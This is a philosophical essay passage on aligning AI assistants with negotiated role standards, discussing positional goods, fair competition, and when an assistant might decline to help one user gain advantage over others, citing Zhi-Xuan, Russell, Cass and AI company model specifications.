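Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that each AI system should be aligned with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with people's preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. People form many of their preferences in response to other people, sometimes under oppressive norms, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people but shouldn't be decisive. A good assistant promotes its user's interests within limits. It might try to talk an angry user out of harming someone, and it might refuse to do the harm itself.

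Such an assistant could help an envious user improve their own house but not damage the neighbor's. The success of a complaint about a bonus would depend on the agreed standard for bonuses, however strongly the user felt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people should be able to reject a standard on reasonable grounds, and that some groups might deserve a veto, such as copyright holders over the copying of their work. A fearful user would be safer if the rival's assistant had to follow the same rules. This is the most promising approach here because people can write separate rules for the three kinds of objection.

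The main difficulty is getting people to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that disagreement often does little damage, because each side can use its own AI system when the systems hardly affect anyone else. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold for systems that seriously harm others. In a contest for rank, an assistant that moves its user up always moves somebody else down. People who already rank high may also have more influence over the rules. The paper calls for fair bargaining but doesn't settle what would make it fair.

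People also disagree about how far an assistant should favor its user. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks it needs some loyalty to its owner. But he rejects robots that are loyal *only* to their owners, and *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticizes him for this.

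Anthropic and OpenAI have written role standards for their models that leave plenty of room to help one user beat another. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation but not to represent that side's interests. It accepts that people seek advantage in ordinary political and economic life, and the criteria it gives are whether they do so openly, by fair means and subject to accountability. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec lets models write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group.

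Such rules can stop an assistant from cheating for its user, but they don't prevent wasteful competition, such as the race to send better cover letters. An assistant that held back on its own would only hurt its user, so a limit would have to apply to everyone, like the rule on hockey helmets. The few companies that make most assistants could agree on a limit more easily than millions of applicants, though competition law might prevent it.

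### When should a system hold someone back?

Suppose an AI tutor could make B's child excel but couldn't do as much for A's child. Withholding it would be leveling down, which means taking a benefit from those who are better off without giving it to anyone else. This often seems pointless or spiteful. Brighouse and Swift argued in 2006 that it makes more sense for positional goods, because extra education for one child can reduce what another child's education is worth in the job market. If so, even people who only want to help the worst off, or to ensure that everyone has enough, have a reason to narrow the gap. But narrowing the gap doesn't help those at the bottom if only their rank matters, as Tyssedal showed with the ten people and three jobs.

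Cass (2023) argues in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* that there are often better options than leveling down. A society could create more good jobs, even if this means allowing some inequality in education. It could also weaken the link between rank and reward, for example by making employers ignore qualifications that a job doesn't require. In Sweden, people have been able to reach high political office through experience in the labor movement, without an elite education. Cass calls education "position-sensitive" because its value in the job market depends on relative position only as long as employers hire in certain ways. First place in a race is "position-defined" because it consists in finishing ahead of the others, so neither remedy can give it to everyone.

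Cass argues that a person's standing as a citizen is also position-defined. People have equal standing if they receive the goods that equal citizenship requires, such as basic liberties and adequate healthcare, and if everyone knows they receive these goods as equals and not out of pity. One group can stand higher only if another stands lower. So no unequal arrangement can give the lowest group a better standing than equality would, however rich the society becomes.

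An AI system could treat the wish to rank above others differently from the wish not to rank below them. A and B can't each rank above the other, but both can have their wish if each wants only not to rank below the other as a citizen. Russell's formula doesn't make this distinction, because it treats the pain of being behind and the pleasure of being ahead in the same way. A system could refuse to help with A's wish to look down on B while still protecting A from being looked down on.

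People can have equal standing even if some are much more famous than others. According to Cass, people can admire an athlete or the owner of a rare painting without treating anyone else as a lesser citizen, so someone who envies the owner has no claim against them. People have a stronger complaint about unfair treatment if it marks them as inferior, and a stronger reason to fear a rival if the rival's money can buy political power. Cass cites Adam Smith's view that commerce made the great landowners less dangerous because they spent their wealth on "trinkets and baubles" rather than on power over others. An AI system could likewise leave people free to compete over paintings but refuse to help them buy influence over a court.

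It will sometimes be hard to tell which kind of wish someone has. Smith observed that a day laborer in his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass imagines a very rich society in which people need cashmere shirts and crocodile-leather shoes to be taken seriously. Someone who asks for such shoes might want to outshine the neighbors or to be treated as their equal. The philosopher John Rawls thought a gap can wound people's self-respect so badly that we can't reasonably expect them to overcome their envy, but Harsanyi's rule would ignore that envy too.

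For the AI tutor, the answer depends on what the advantage leads to. If B's child merely learns more and earns more, Cass's argument gives little reason to withhold the tutor. If such tutors help a closed elite pass political and economic power down to its children, there is a much stronger reason to limit them or provide them to everyone. Cass doesn't settle how much inequality equal standing allows. That depends partly on what people can get with wealth and education in a particular society and on how they treat those who have less, so the same tutor might be harmless in one country but threaten equal citizenship in another.
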